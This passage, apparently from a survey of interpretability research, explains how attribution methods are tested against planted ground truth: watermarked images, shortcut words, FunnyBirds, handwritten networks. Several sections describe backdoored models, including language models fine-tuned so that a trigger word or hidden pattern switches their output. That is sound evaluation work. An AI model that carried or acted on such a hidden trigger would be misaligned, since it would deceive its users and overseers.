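The tester also has to know which pixels a correct map should highlight. A network can recognise a negative image by its lack of a watermark, in which case the map should highlight the corner where the watermark would have been. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the joint effective region, which contains every pixel that any of the possible alterations would change. If positive images had a watermark at the top and negative images had one at the bottom, the region would include both places in every image.

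They criticise two earlier designs on these grounds. In BAM's dog series, a scene network could in principle rely on the scenery alone even when the dog predicts the label, although Yang and Kim's deletions suggest that their networks did use the dog when it was informative. In a 2020 test by Adebayo and colleagues, dogs always appeared on one kind of background and birds on another, and the correct map was supposed to highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on that dataset and found that it was highly accurate when shown the animal alone, the background alone or both.

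High accuracy shows which features decide the model's answer, but other features can still change its output. Suppose a watermark shifts the class score by 10 and the bird's wing shifts it by 1. The watermark always determines the predicted class, so accuracy is perfect, but a faithful map would still give the wing one eleventh of the total importance.

### Saliency maps of altered bird photographs

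For their image experiments, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each of eight bird species, grouped into four pairs that an earlier network had often confused, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. They altered the images by blurring them, changing the brightness, shifting the hue, or adding pixel noise or a watermark. They trained 100 networks from scratch, each on one pair of species and one alteration, with $r = 0.5$. The analysis used only the 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy.

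The metric is the share of a map's total score that falls inside the joint effective region $F$:

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. The share should be close to 100%, because nothing outside the region predicts the label. For a random map, the share would equal the fraction of the image that the region covers.

None of the five methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) came consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. Every method's results depended on the kind of alteration. The methods often found a watermark more easily when it was present than when its absence indicated the class. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a network checks for the watermark and predicts the negative class if it finds none. Methods like LIME can hide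 a watermark that is present but cannot add a missing one.

Two further experiments tested whether the scores track what the network is doing. As a network's accuracy rises during training, it must be relying more on the planted feature, so the share should rise too. It rose clearly only for SHAP with watermarks, and the other trends were weak or noisy. SHAP also found conspicuous watermarks more easily than faint ones, although the networks used both. This makes it less useful, because a developer can see a conspicuous watermark without help.

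A last experiment varied $r$ from 0.5 to 1.0, so that the birds themselves became informative again. There is then no single correct share, but Shapley values provide a lower bound. Let $a(S)$ be the accuracy with only the features in $S$ available, $M$ the planted features and $O$ the original ones. The planted features' Shapley value is

$$v(M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(M) - a(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(M \cup O) - a(O)\big]$$

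For a perfect classifier, $a(M) = a(M \cup O) = 1$ and $a(\varnothing) = 0.5$, while label flipping keeps $a(O)$ at or below $r$. The planted features' share of the total accuracy gain of 0.5 is therefore at least $1.5 - r$, which is 100% at $r = 0.5$ and 70% at $r = 0.8$. SHAP's share for watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as it should. The gradient followed the predicted range only on images that contained the watermark. For the other alterations, neither method showed the predicted pattern. The comparison is a little unfair to SHAP, because the bound applies to shares of accuracy over a whole dataset, while SHAP divides up the output for one image.

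Speckle in a map also lowers its Attr%. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a watermark covers 5% of the pixels, that each of these scores 10, and that every other pixel scores 1. The watermark would be obvious on the map, but its share would be only 34%. Some of the low shares may therefore reflect background noise in the maps rather than a failure to find the feature. The weak response of Attr% to rising accuracy is more worrying, because such noise should not hide a large change in what the network relies on.

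### Attention weights and rationales

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on text. Some text models use an attention mechanism, which gives each position in the text a weight and combines the positions in proportion to their weights. People often read these weights as importance scores. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Their model could only predict the labels accurately by using the articles, and it reached over 97% accuracy. Yet the articles received just 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

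They then made the articles in one half of each review predict the label and those in the other half vary at random. Over eleven training runs with the useful articles in the first half, those articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. In one run the attention fell on exactly the right words, but this did not hold across the other runs. With the useful articles in the second half, the useless ones received slightly more attention than the useful ones. One likely reason is that the model reads the whole review in both directions before it assigns any weights, so information about an article may already have spread to neighbouring positions. The weight on a position therefore does not necessarily show how much the model used the word there.

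In a rationale model, one part selects some of the words, and a second part classifies the text from those words alone. Zhou and colleagues tested two such models, one of which learns its selection by reinforcement learning. When all the articles predicted the label, both models selected them almost perfectly, apart from one version that tended to pick the first few words of each review. When only half of the articles predicted the label, the models still selected almost nothing but articles, but they included many useless ones, and the reinforcement learning model did so more often. Even though the classifier sees only the selected words, it may not use all of them.

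Zhou and colleagues recommend that before explaining a real model, developers train a similar one that is certain to use a known feature and check that their chosen method finds that feature.

### Planted words in text classifiers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, leave the original task in place. They add new examples to a real dataset until it is 20% larger. In each new example, made-up words that occur nowhere in the original texts determine the label. The rest of the data keeps its normal labels, so the model has to learn both the real task and the shortcut, as it might with a flawed real dataset. The shortcuts come in three kinds:

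- A single word determines the label.
- A word determines the label only if a second, context word is also present.
- Two words are present, and their order determines the label.

The two-word shortcuts imitate a flaw in models that rate film reviews. Such models learn to rely on phrases like "3 out of 10", where "3" alone means nothing, and largely ignore the rest of the review.

Two checks establish that a model uses the shortcut. The model must score close to 100% on test examples that all contain the shortcut, and a model trained on the original data must score no better than chance on the same examples. Every model passed, with those trained with shortcuts scoring at least 99.7% and the others 50%. Accuracy on the original test sets fell by at most 0.6 points.

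Bastings and colleagues tested two kinds of model, an LSTM, which reads a text word by word, and BERT, an early transformer. They ranked the words in each text by score and measured precision, the fraction of shortcut words among the top $k$, where $k$ is the number of words in the shortcut. The results for long film reviews show how much depends on the model and on small details of the method:

| Method | LSTM: single word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: single word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair |
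|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of vector | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient, mean of vector | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

(For Integrated Gradients, the baseline is the "unknown word" symbol for the LSTM and the "masked word" symbol for BERT. LIME uses 3,000 altered inputs and the "unknown word" symbol for both, and the mean-gradient row for BERT starts from the score before its conversion to a probability.)

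The first two rows come from the same gradients. A text model represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, which has to be turned into one score. If the list is $(4, -4)$, its length is about 5.7 but its mean is 0, because the positive and negative parts cancel. Taking the length gave a precision of at least 0.99 for BERT on seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, while taking the mean never gave more than 0.46. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another group, using the mean, had found single-word shortcuts only 12 to 13% of the time.

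The choice of baseline also affects the results. With an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients did no better on BERT than gradient times input, and its precision for single-word shortcuts in the film reviews fell from 0.99 to 0.59. A method can also work on an easy shortcut and fail on a slightly harder one. In the LSTM, gradient times input found all the single-word shortcuts but only about a third of the shortcut words when context mattered. These figures come from one training run per model, so small differences mean little, but most differences in the table are large.

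The two checks do not confirm that a model uses both words of a two-word shortcut. Every test example contains both words, so a model that responded to only one could also score 100%. The training data discourage this, because some ordinary examples contain one of the words with an unrelated label, and the model would do worse on those. The LSTM gradient's precision of about 0.5 usually means that it ranked one shortcut word at the top and missed the other. The gradient may have failed, or the model may have relied mainly on one word.

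### Backdoor triggers as ground truth

A backdoor trigger is a planted pattern that makes a model give a chosen output whenever it appears. The model otherwise behaves normally. For example, an image network might recognise harvesters correctly but label any picture with a yellow square in the corner as a tench, a kind of fish. The trigger changes the answer whatever else the picture shows, so a good attribution map for the wrong answer should highlight the square.

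Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, tested seven attribution methods on 36 such networks, varying the trigger's size, colour, shape, texture and position. For each map, they drew a rectangle around the highlighted area and scored it with two measures. Intersection over union (IOU) is the area shared by the rectangle and the trigger, divided by the total area they cover. A rectangle of 20 by 20 pixels inside a trigger of 40 by 40 has an IOU of $400/1600 = 0.25$. The recovering rate is how often the network returned to the correct answer when they replaced everything inside the rectangle with the original pixels.

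The two measures can give very different results. For one ResNet-50 with a small trigger in the corner, Grad-CAM had an IOU of 0.16 but a recovering rate of 100%, because its rectangle contained the whole trigger and a large area outside it. A method that highlighted the entire image would score well on recovering rate alone.

LIME had the best recovering rate on 14 of the 18 networks that had learned several triggers and on 8 of the 18 that had learned one. Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME revealed the entire trigger. This is true of some images, but LIME's average IOU did not exceed 0.70 on any network. For large triggers on VGG-16, the gradient often highlighted only the edges, and the network still gave the wrong answer after the highlighted pixels were removed.

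They argue that restoring the original pixels avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because the network was trained on images both with and without the trigger. But if the rectangle covers half of the trigger, the restored image still contains the other half, and the training data may not have included half-triggers. Restoring pixels therefore reduces the problem compared with filling the rectangle with grey, but doesn't eliminate it.

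#### The scoring can reverse the ranking

Ya, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, found three faults in this scoring. It took absolute values for some methods and not for others. It selected the highlighted pixels with a fixed threshold, which can keep many pixels in one map and few in another. It also compared rectangles, which fit poorly around a trigger with an irregular shape. Their corrected version takes absolute values for every method, selects exactly as many pixels as the trigger contains, and compares those pixels with the trigger directly.

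LIME's average rank among the seven methods improved from 6.25 to 1.00 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and from 6.50 to 1.25 on a set of traffic signs. Its IOU for a white square in the corner of the CIFAR-10 images rose from 0.002 to 0.979, although neither the networks nor LIME had changed. Grad-CAM came last on both datasets under the corrected scoring, probably because its coarse maps cannot isolate a few pixels.

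The triggers may partly explain LIME's success, because a plain square that stands out from its surroundings can easily form one of the patches that LIME scores. Zhou and colleagues similarly point out that LIME may miss a less visible alteration when it divides the image into patches. Lin and colleagues saw a similar effect with two other methods that cover up parts of the image. Both did better when the trigger was in a fixed corner than when its position varied, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the fixed grid of areas that these methods cover.

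### The BackX benchmark

BackX, from *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024), also uses triggers as ground truth, but it starts from four criteria that a benchmark should meet:

- The model stays the same throughout the test.
- The altered inputs stay close to the data that the model knows.
- The tester can check the scores against a known truth.
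- The metrics respond when an attribution gets better or worse.

A test that deletes pixels meets the first criterion but has trouble with the second and third. Retraining the model after each deletion helps with unfamiliar inputs, but the tester is then examining a different model. With a backdoored network, the tester can keep the model fixed, has a clean copy of every image, and knows where the trigger is.

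The procedure ranks the pixels of a triggered image by the explanation method's scores and replaces the top-scored ones with pixels from the clean copy. Trigger recall, the first of three measurements, is the fraction of the trigger's pixels that are among the top-scored ones. The attack success rate is the fraction of images for which the model still gives the trigger's chosen output after the replacement, so a good method should lower it quickly. The fractional logit change is the change in that output's raw score, expressed as a fraction.

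If a trigger has nine pixels and a method places six of them among its nine top-scored pixels, trigger recall is 67%. If the model still gives the trigger's output for 20 of 100 images after the replacement, the attack success rate is 20%. The success rate changes only when the predicted class flips. The logit change can also show partial progress, such as when a score falls a long way but remains the highest.

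A tester has to decide whether to rank pixels by their signed scores or by their absolute values, and the sign means different things in different methods. If a trigger has black and white pixels, the black ones help to produce the chosen output, but making one of them brighter would lower the output's score, so its gradient is negative. A signed ranking would put that pixel near the bottom, although the model depends on it. For Integrated Gradients, a negative score means the pixel counted against the output compared with the baseline. Taking absolute values would then rank a pixel that opposes the output as highly as one that supports it.

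BackX treats both such processing of the scores and the choice of which model output to explain as confounding factors. Bastings and colleagues found that processing can have a large effect, as letting positive and negative scores cancel within a word more than halved the gradient's precision on BERT. A benchmark that applies one rule to all methods may therefore measure how well the rule suits each method as much as how well the methods work.

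BackX compares nine attribution methods, but LIME, SHAP and LRP are not among them. Its ranking cannot confirm or contradict LIME's first place in the corrected test by Ya and colleagues, or SHAP's first place in the bird experiments.

### The model may use only part of what the tester planted

All these tests treat the planted region as the correct answer, but a model may have learned only part of it. Lin and colleagues saw this with an AlexNet network when they replaced almost all of a small trigger and the few remaining pixels still caused the wrong answer. If part of a trigger is enough, the planted region is only an upper limit on how much of the feature the model used.

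Suppose a trigger has nine pixels and the model responds to only four. An accurate map that highlights nine pixels ranks those four first and fills the other five places with other pixels. If all five lie outside the trigger, recall is 44% and the IOU is $4/14$, or 0.29, so the map looks like a failure on both metrics, although precision over its top four pixels is 100%. It is therefore safer to penalise a method for highlighting pixels outside the trigger than for failing to cover all of it. Another useful test is to restore the highlighted pixels to their original values and check whether the output changes, because the tester need not know which of the nine pixels mattered. This test is less helpful when several parts of a trigger are each sufficient, since restoring only one part leaves the output unchanged.

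Ya and colleagues also found that a network can respond to patterns that nobody planted. Their search found many patterns that lay far from the original trigger but produced the same output and worked better. When they repeated the evaluation with three of these patterns per dataset, the ranking of explanation methods changed. On traffic signs, LIME's average rank worsened from 1.25 to 3.00, and a method that covers up groups of pixels ranked first. These patterns are also imperfect ground truth, because the network may respond to only part of each one.

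Their remedy is to penalise the network during training for responding to patterns that differ from the planted one. On CIFAR-10, the fraction of effective patterns close to the original trigger rose from 42% to 100%, as measured by one search method. LIME again ranked first on both datasets. Accuracy on normal images fell, from 92% to 78% on CIFAR-10, but this matters little for a network that exists only for testing. The definition of "close" is generous, however. On CIFAR-10, a pattern counts as close if its IOU with the trigger exceeds 0.3, and three of the trigger's nine pixels would already give 0.33. The remedy therefore protects better against patterns elsewhere in the image than against partial use of the trigger.

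A model may also combine the planted feature with others. Random relabelling prevents this in the model's answers, because no other feature predicts the label. It can still happen with backdoors and planted words, because the rest of the input keeps its normal meaning. A network that labels a picture of a harvester "tench" may still detect the harvester, and its score for "tench" may depend on both the harvester and the planted feature. Bastings and colleagues checked for this by testing on examples where the shortcut contradicts the original label, and their results were very similar.

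Planted features are also usually simpler than natural ones. A white square or a made-up word has a definite place in the input, and nothing else looks like it. Some methods failed when two words were planted instead of one, and changes in brightness or hue were harder to find than a watermark. A model that relies on sentence structure or on the texture of a tissue sample may be harder still to explain, and Bastings and colleagues doubt that anyone could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words. A method that misses a planted square has a clear problem, but finding the square is an easy test, in which the tester also knew what to look for.

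### Recent tests on language models

Researchers now also use planted features to test explanations of language models. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) plants actors' names in film reviews, which are closer to a natural flaw than made-up words are. It introduces a method that identifies the attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words) whose output shifts the prediction towards one label, then traces their contribution back to individual words. The paper compares the resulting scores with those of Integrated Gradients and LIME for detecting shortcuts.

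*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) tests explanations of classifiers that combine many predictions, each based on a random part of the input. In one setting, on film reviews with planted backdoor words, its own method found 89% of the words and Shapley values found 49%. However, the experimenters computed Shapley values for the underlying single model, because the whole ensemble would have required too much computation. Some of the gap may come from explaining a different model.

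*LLM Forensics* (2026) studies language models with a planted backdoor that switches their output to French. It scores the models' internal features instead of words. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into simpler components. Each feature's score is its activation times the gradient, which approximates the effect of removing the feature. The experimenters could also intervene on a feature directly and see whether the backdoor still worked.

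The two approaches gave different results in the late layers. In layer 31 of a model with eight billion parameters, three features were among the twenty highest-scored on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. A feature there can score highly because it helps produce the French words, even though changing it does not control the backdoor. Knowing that a model has a backdoor is therefore not enough to decide which internal features a method should highlight. Features that respond to the trigger and features that help produce the French both contribute to the output, but someone who wants to disable the backdoor needs the first kind.

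## Models and tasks whose important features can be calculated

A tester who plants a feature knows what a correct map should highlight, but usually not how much importance each of the other features should get. To calculate every feature's importance, the tester needs either a task that lets them cleanly remove any part of the input or a model simple enough to work through by hand. In both cases, the tester must first define importance, and which attribution method scores best can depend on that definition.

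The function $f = \min(1, a + b)$ equals 1 at $a = 1$ and $b = 1$. Setting either feature to its baseline of 0 leaves the output at 1, so removing one feature at a time gives importances of $(0, 0)$. The gradient is also $(0, 0)$, because the function is flat where the sum exceeds 1. The Shapley values are $(0.5, 0.5)$, because whichever feature is added first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing. Integrated Gradients also gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, because each feature has a slope of 1 over the first half of the path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ and a slope of 0 over the second half.

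If true importance is defined as the effect of removing one feature, the gradient is correct for both features here and Integrated Gradients is wrong for both, but the reverse is true if importance is defined as a feature's share of the output.

### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) used computer graphics to create 50 species of cartoon bird. Each species combines one of 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings. The 50,000 training images and 500 test images vary in lighting, viewpoint and background objects. The software can leave out a beak and draw whatever lies behind it, instead of leaving a grey hole.

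To make incomplete birds familiar to the network, Hesse and colleagues also removed a random number of parts, from none to all five, from the birds in half of the training images. When the remaining parts fitted several species, they trained the network to treat all of those species as equally correct. The importance of part $j$ is then

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's raw score for the bird's species and $x \setminus S_j$ is the same image without part $j$. If the score falls from 12 to 7 without the tail and from 12 to 11 without the beak (invented numbers), their importances are 5 and 1.

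To test an attribution method, Hesse and colleagues add up a map's scores within each of the five parts and compare the order of these totals with the order of the parts' true importance. The result runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5 when the two orders are unrelated. A separate completeness score, which doesn't depend on order, measures whether the parts that a map marks as important are enough to keep the prediction, whether removing them changes it, and whether the map leaves out parts and background objects that hardly matter.

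| Method | VGG-16: completeness | VGG-16: order | ResNet-50: completeness | ResNet-50: order | ViT-B/16: completeness | ViT-B/16: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Gradient times input | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

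(RISE hides random areas of the image many times and scores each pixel by the model's average output when that pixel is visible. ViT-B/16 is a transformer.)

Most methods were better at finding the important parts than at ranking them by importance. Even the best order score in the table, 0.79, corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.58. On ResNet-50, the four methods' order scores are within 0.05 of each other, and retraining a network changed this score by up to 0.03, so none is clearly best. Hesse and colleagues found the same weakness in all 24 combinations of network and method they tested.

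Part of the difficulty may come from the ground truth itself. The 50 species are a random sample of 2,592 possible combinations, so four parts usually identify a bird as well as five do. The chance that no other species shares the remaining four parts is about 86% if the tail is missing and about 96% if the eyes are missing. An ideal classifier would then be just as sure of the species without the missing part, which is the same redundancy as in $\min(1, a + b)$. The true order therefore depends largely on how far the raw score falls when the remaining evidence is still sufficient. That drop is a real property of the network, but an attribution method that divides credit among redundant parts need not reproduce it. Hesse and colleagues put "ground truth" in quotation marks for a similar reason, since their calculation assumes that the network processes each part individually, which may not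 be true.

### Questions about coloured shapes

An earlier benchmark, from *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020), identifies the important region without removing anything. It uses computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects on a grey surface. A network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" A small program generates each question and can also pick out the sphere, so the tester knows which object the answer depends on. The network answered 98.2% of these simple questions correctly.

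The main metric is again the share of a map's total score that falls on the right object. LRP reached 0.85, Integrated Gradients 0.71 and Guided Backpropagation 0.58, while Grad-CAM was among the two worst methods. The Integrated Gradients result used the average image colour as the baseline. With a black baseline, its share fell to 0.27, since every pixel of the grey surface differs from black and can receive a score.

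These are best-case figures, because Arras and colleagues tried several versions of each method and kept the one that scored highest on this same benchmark. Someone explaining a real model has no such score to tune against. (Samek is also one of the inventors of LRP, which had many settings to choose from.)

The network could rely on something other than the sphere. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, which only the object's own pixels can answer. The scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02, which suggests that the network uses the right object for the other questions too. Complex questions are harder to score. For "How many objects are left of the grey cube?", the correct region could be the cube alone or the cube and the objects to be counted. Arras and colleagues found no unique way to define the relevant objects, so they supply three alternative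 regions for such questions.

### Silhouettes, time series and tables

In 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the bird benchmark to three other kinds of data, keeping the same definition of $g_j$. They first turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which left 47 species that differ in shape. They then traced each silhouette's outline and recorded the distance of each point from the centre, producing a time series of up to 1,251 steps. Removing a wing from the picture changes the corresponding stretch of the series. The third dataset is an unrelated table with three numerical features.

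The classifiers had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.89 for silhouettes, 0.63 for time series and 0.98 for the table. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that the low score for time series does not undermine the test. They are right for this kind of ground truth, because even a poor classifier responds to a missing wing in a definite way, and the explanation has to match that response.

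The similarity score, SIM, compares the true and estimated importances as distributions. It adds up the smaller of the two values for each feature, so identical distributions score 1. For silhouettes, an AUC also measures how well a map separates important places from random ones, with 0.5 being chance.

| Method | Silhouettes: SIM | Silhouettes: AUC | Time series: SIM | Table: SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
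| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | – |
| LORE | – | – | – | 0.784 |

(DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network. KernelSHAP is the version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model. LORE derives rules from inputs close to the one it explains.)

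On silhouettes, LIME ranks last by SIM and first by AUC. LIME and KernelSHAP use patches that separate the bird from the background, which raises their AUC even when they give high scores to the wrong part of the bird. The leading methods by SIM differ by only 0.002, with a standard deviation across images of about 0.43, so their order is not meaningful. A plausible cause of KernelSHAP's near-zero score on time series is that it treated every time step as an independent feature, although neighbouring steps depend on each other.

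The table has the most striking result, with the plain gradient far ahead of everything else.

### When the truth is itself a gradient

Removing a number from a table has no obvious meaning, unlike taking a wing off a bird. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead lower one feature by 0.01 and record the change in the model's output. Each feature in the table takes values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, so the altered row is still an ordinary member of the dataset, and no baseline is needed. But the change in output divided by the step size is approximately the slope, which is what the gradient method calculates, so this definition of importance favours the gradient method by construction.

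The rule behind the labels shows how much this matters. A row is positive if

$$s = 0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6$$

At $(1, 0.5, 0.5)$, the sum $s$ is about 0.77, of which $x_1$ contributes 0.50, $x_2$ 0.18 and $x_3$ 0.09. The sine curve is flat at $x_1 = 1$, however, so lowering $x_1$ by one step has almost no effect. Here are the shares of importance if one explains $s$ directly:

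| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step down | 1% | 66% | 33% |
| Gradient | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| Reset to zero | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 65% | 23% | 12% |

With the one-step truth, the gradient has a SIM of 0.99 and Integrated Gradients has 0.36. If the truth were the effect of resetting a feature to zero, Integrated Gradients would score 1 and the gradient 0.35. The benchmark's figures differ because it explains a trained network rather than $s$, but the reported gap between 0.980 and 0.642 is in the expected direction. The gradient's high score mainly confirms that it measures slopes, and is not evidence that Integrated Gradients or KernelSHAP give a wrong account of how much each feature contributed.

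*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) shows that defining true importance by slopes does not always help gradient methods. Katakam generated three tables, each with 20 features and three classes, using a linear rule, a nonlinear rule and a rule with products of features. Only five or six of the features affect the labels. A feature's true importance is the slope of the class's score with respect to that feature, multiplied by the feature's value. Because the features are standardised, this value is also the feature's distance from its average. Katakam calculated the slopes exactly for the linear rule and estimated them from small changes in the features for the other two.

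This is the formula for gradient times input, yet that method did poorly. Its average rank correlation with the truth was 0.52 on the linear table, 0.40 on the nonlinear one and 0.43 on the one with products. SHAP did better on all three (0.64, 0.51 and 0.47). Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, had the highest correlations (0.71, 0.52 and 0.53). It multiplies the gradient by a matrix averaged over the training data, which strengthens the directions in which the model's output usually varies and suppresses the rest.

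Katakam's ground truth comes from the rule that generated the data, whereas the other table's comes from the trained network. Katakam's networks fitted their training data perfectly, including labels that random noise had changed, and memorising this noise may have made them respond to irrelevant features. On the linear table, gradient times input gave 30% of the total score to irrelevant features and AGOP-IxG gave 7%. Katakam treats a lower figure as better, but the higher figure could describe the network more accurately.

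The linear truth can also assign importance to features that don't affect the label. The label is the class with the highest score, so a feature that adds the same amount to all three scores never changes it. Suppose one feature has a weight of 1.5 in every class. No network could learn those weights from the labels, and a perfect classifier could ignore the feature, but the formula still gives it a large share of the importance. A correct explanation of that classifier could therefore score badly.

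### Networks written by hand

Setting a network's weights by hand removes uncertainty about what it learned. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks that each show one kind of behaviour, much as programmers write unit tests for single functions. In one network, a switch cancels the effect of a numerical feature, just as taking a fever drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. In another, the switch changes the feature's weight. Others compute a logical AND or OR. The table lists the mean squared error of each method's scores, so lower is better.

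| Method | Switch cancels a feature | Switch changes a weight | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| LIME, linear | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

KernelSHAP and the sampling method both estimate Shapley values, so the large gaps between their errors must come from how they estimate those values, not from how importance is defined. Other differences in the table result from the definition, because Lee and colleagues calculate the true importance differently for different networks.

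For the two networks with switches, Lee and colleagues calculated importance by resetting the numerical feature $x$ and the switch $c$ to zero one after the other. In the cancelling network, they reset the switch first. Suppose the output is $x$ when $c = 0$ and 0 when $c = 1$, and the input is $x = 1$, $c = 1$. Resetting the switch raises the output from 0 to 1, so its importance is $-1$. Resetting $x$ then lowers the output from 1 to 0, so its importance is $+1$. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input assigned both features zero importance, which they attribute to a known weakness of gradient methods.

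In the network where the switch changes a weight, $x$ is reset first. Once $x$ is zero, changing its weight has no effect, so the switch's true importance is always zero. But cancelling a feature also means changing its weight, in this case to zero, so the same order could be used for the cancelling network. Both features would then have a true importance of zero, and the answer that counted as a failure would be exactly right. Shapley values average over the two orders and give $(0.5, -0.5)$, so they would not be fully correct under either order.

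AND and OR have another rule, which divides the credit equally among the inputs that would have to change. For an AND of ten true inputs whose output is $+1$ for true and $-1$ for false, each input gets 0.2. Switching any one input to false would change the output by 2, so a ground truth based on removing one input at a time would give each input 2, ten times as much. Integrated Gradients has zero error on AND because Lee and colleagues chose the equal-division rule.

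Some of the failures may also be specific to handwritten networks. When Lee and colleagues trained an ordinary network to do the cancelling task, the error of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.175 to 0.060, even though the trained network was less accurate. They suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so the gradient rarely vanishes completely.

The results are easier to trust for features with no effect, because every definition of importance gives them a score of zero. One handwritten classifier includes features that add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the prediction, unlike BAM's common features. DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on this test, which Lee and colleagues traced to Captum, a widely used software library. Captum applied a normalisation step when explaining class probabilities, but the original DeepLIFT paper recommends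 it for the raw scores. When the step was applied as the paper recommends, the error fell to zero.

Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with one billion parameters to reply with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contains the word "Bumfuzzle". They trained a second version more aggressively on the trigger, and it lost most of its ability to do school mathematics. For the second version, deleting one word at a time gave the trigger a perfect score of 1.00, compared with 0.67 for sampled Shapley values and 0.04 for Integrated Gradients. For the first version, which kept its other abilities, no method scored above 0.08.

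### Cutting the connection

Experimenters can get a similar certainty in a large trained network by disconnecting part of the input. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid and passed each one separately through the convolutional layers to its own final classifier. The class score for the top-left photograph therefore cannot depend on the other three, and any importance a method assigns to them when explaining that score is an error. In this setting, which they call DiFull, they put a photograph of the same class in the bottom-right corner to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class.

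Gradient-based methods were almost perfect, since the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Covering up small areas one at a time also worked well. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class because its weights average the gradient over the whole grid. This averaging is harmless in an ordinary ResNet, where the last convolutional layer feeds an average over the whole image, so the gradient is the same at every position. DiFull removes that property, so Grad-CAM's failure here may not carry over to the networks people normally explain with it.

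The test also does not measure whether a map is accurate within the connected cell. A map that scattered random scores across the top-left photograph and left the rest of the grid blank would pass, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot judge attributions within the cell. On an ordinary grid with no cut connections, gradient maps of the input pixels were nearly as likely to highlight the wrong photographs as the right one.

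Rao and colleagues found that such comparisons can also be unfair because the methods explain different parts of the network. Grad-CAM usually explains only the part from the final convolutional layer onwards, while gradient methods explain the whole network down to the pixels. When the researchers applied Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to the same layer as Grad-CAM, both located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM did. Some of Grad-CAM's good results in other benchmarks may therefore reflect an easier task.

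### Transformers with a known internal mechanism

Scores for input features do not show how a model gets from the input to its answer. For example, a language model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". An attribution map can show that the names matter, but not that one component detects the repeated name, a second passes this on, and a third raises the score of every name except the repeated one. Researchers call such a set of components and the connections between them a circuit. Testing a method for finding circuits requires a model whose circuit is already known.

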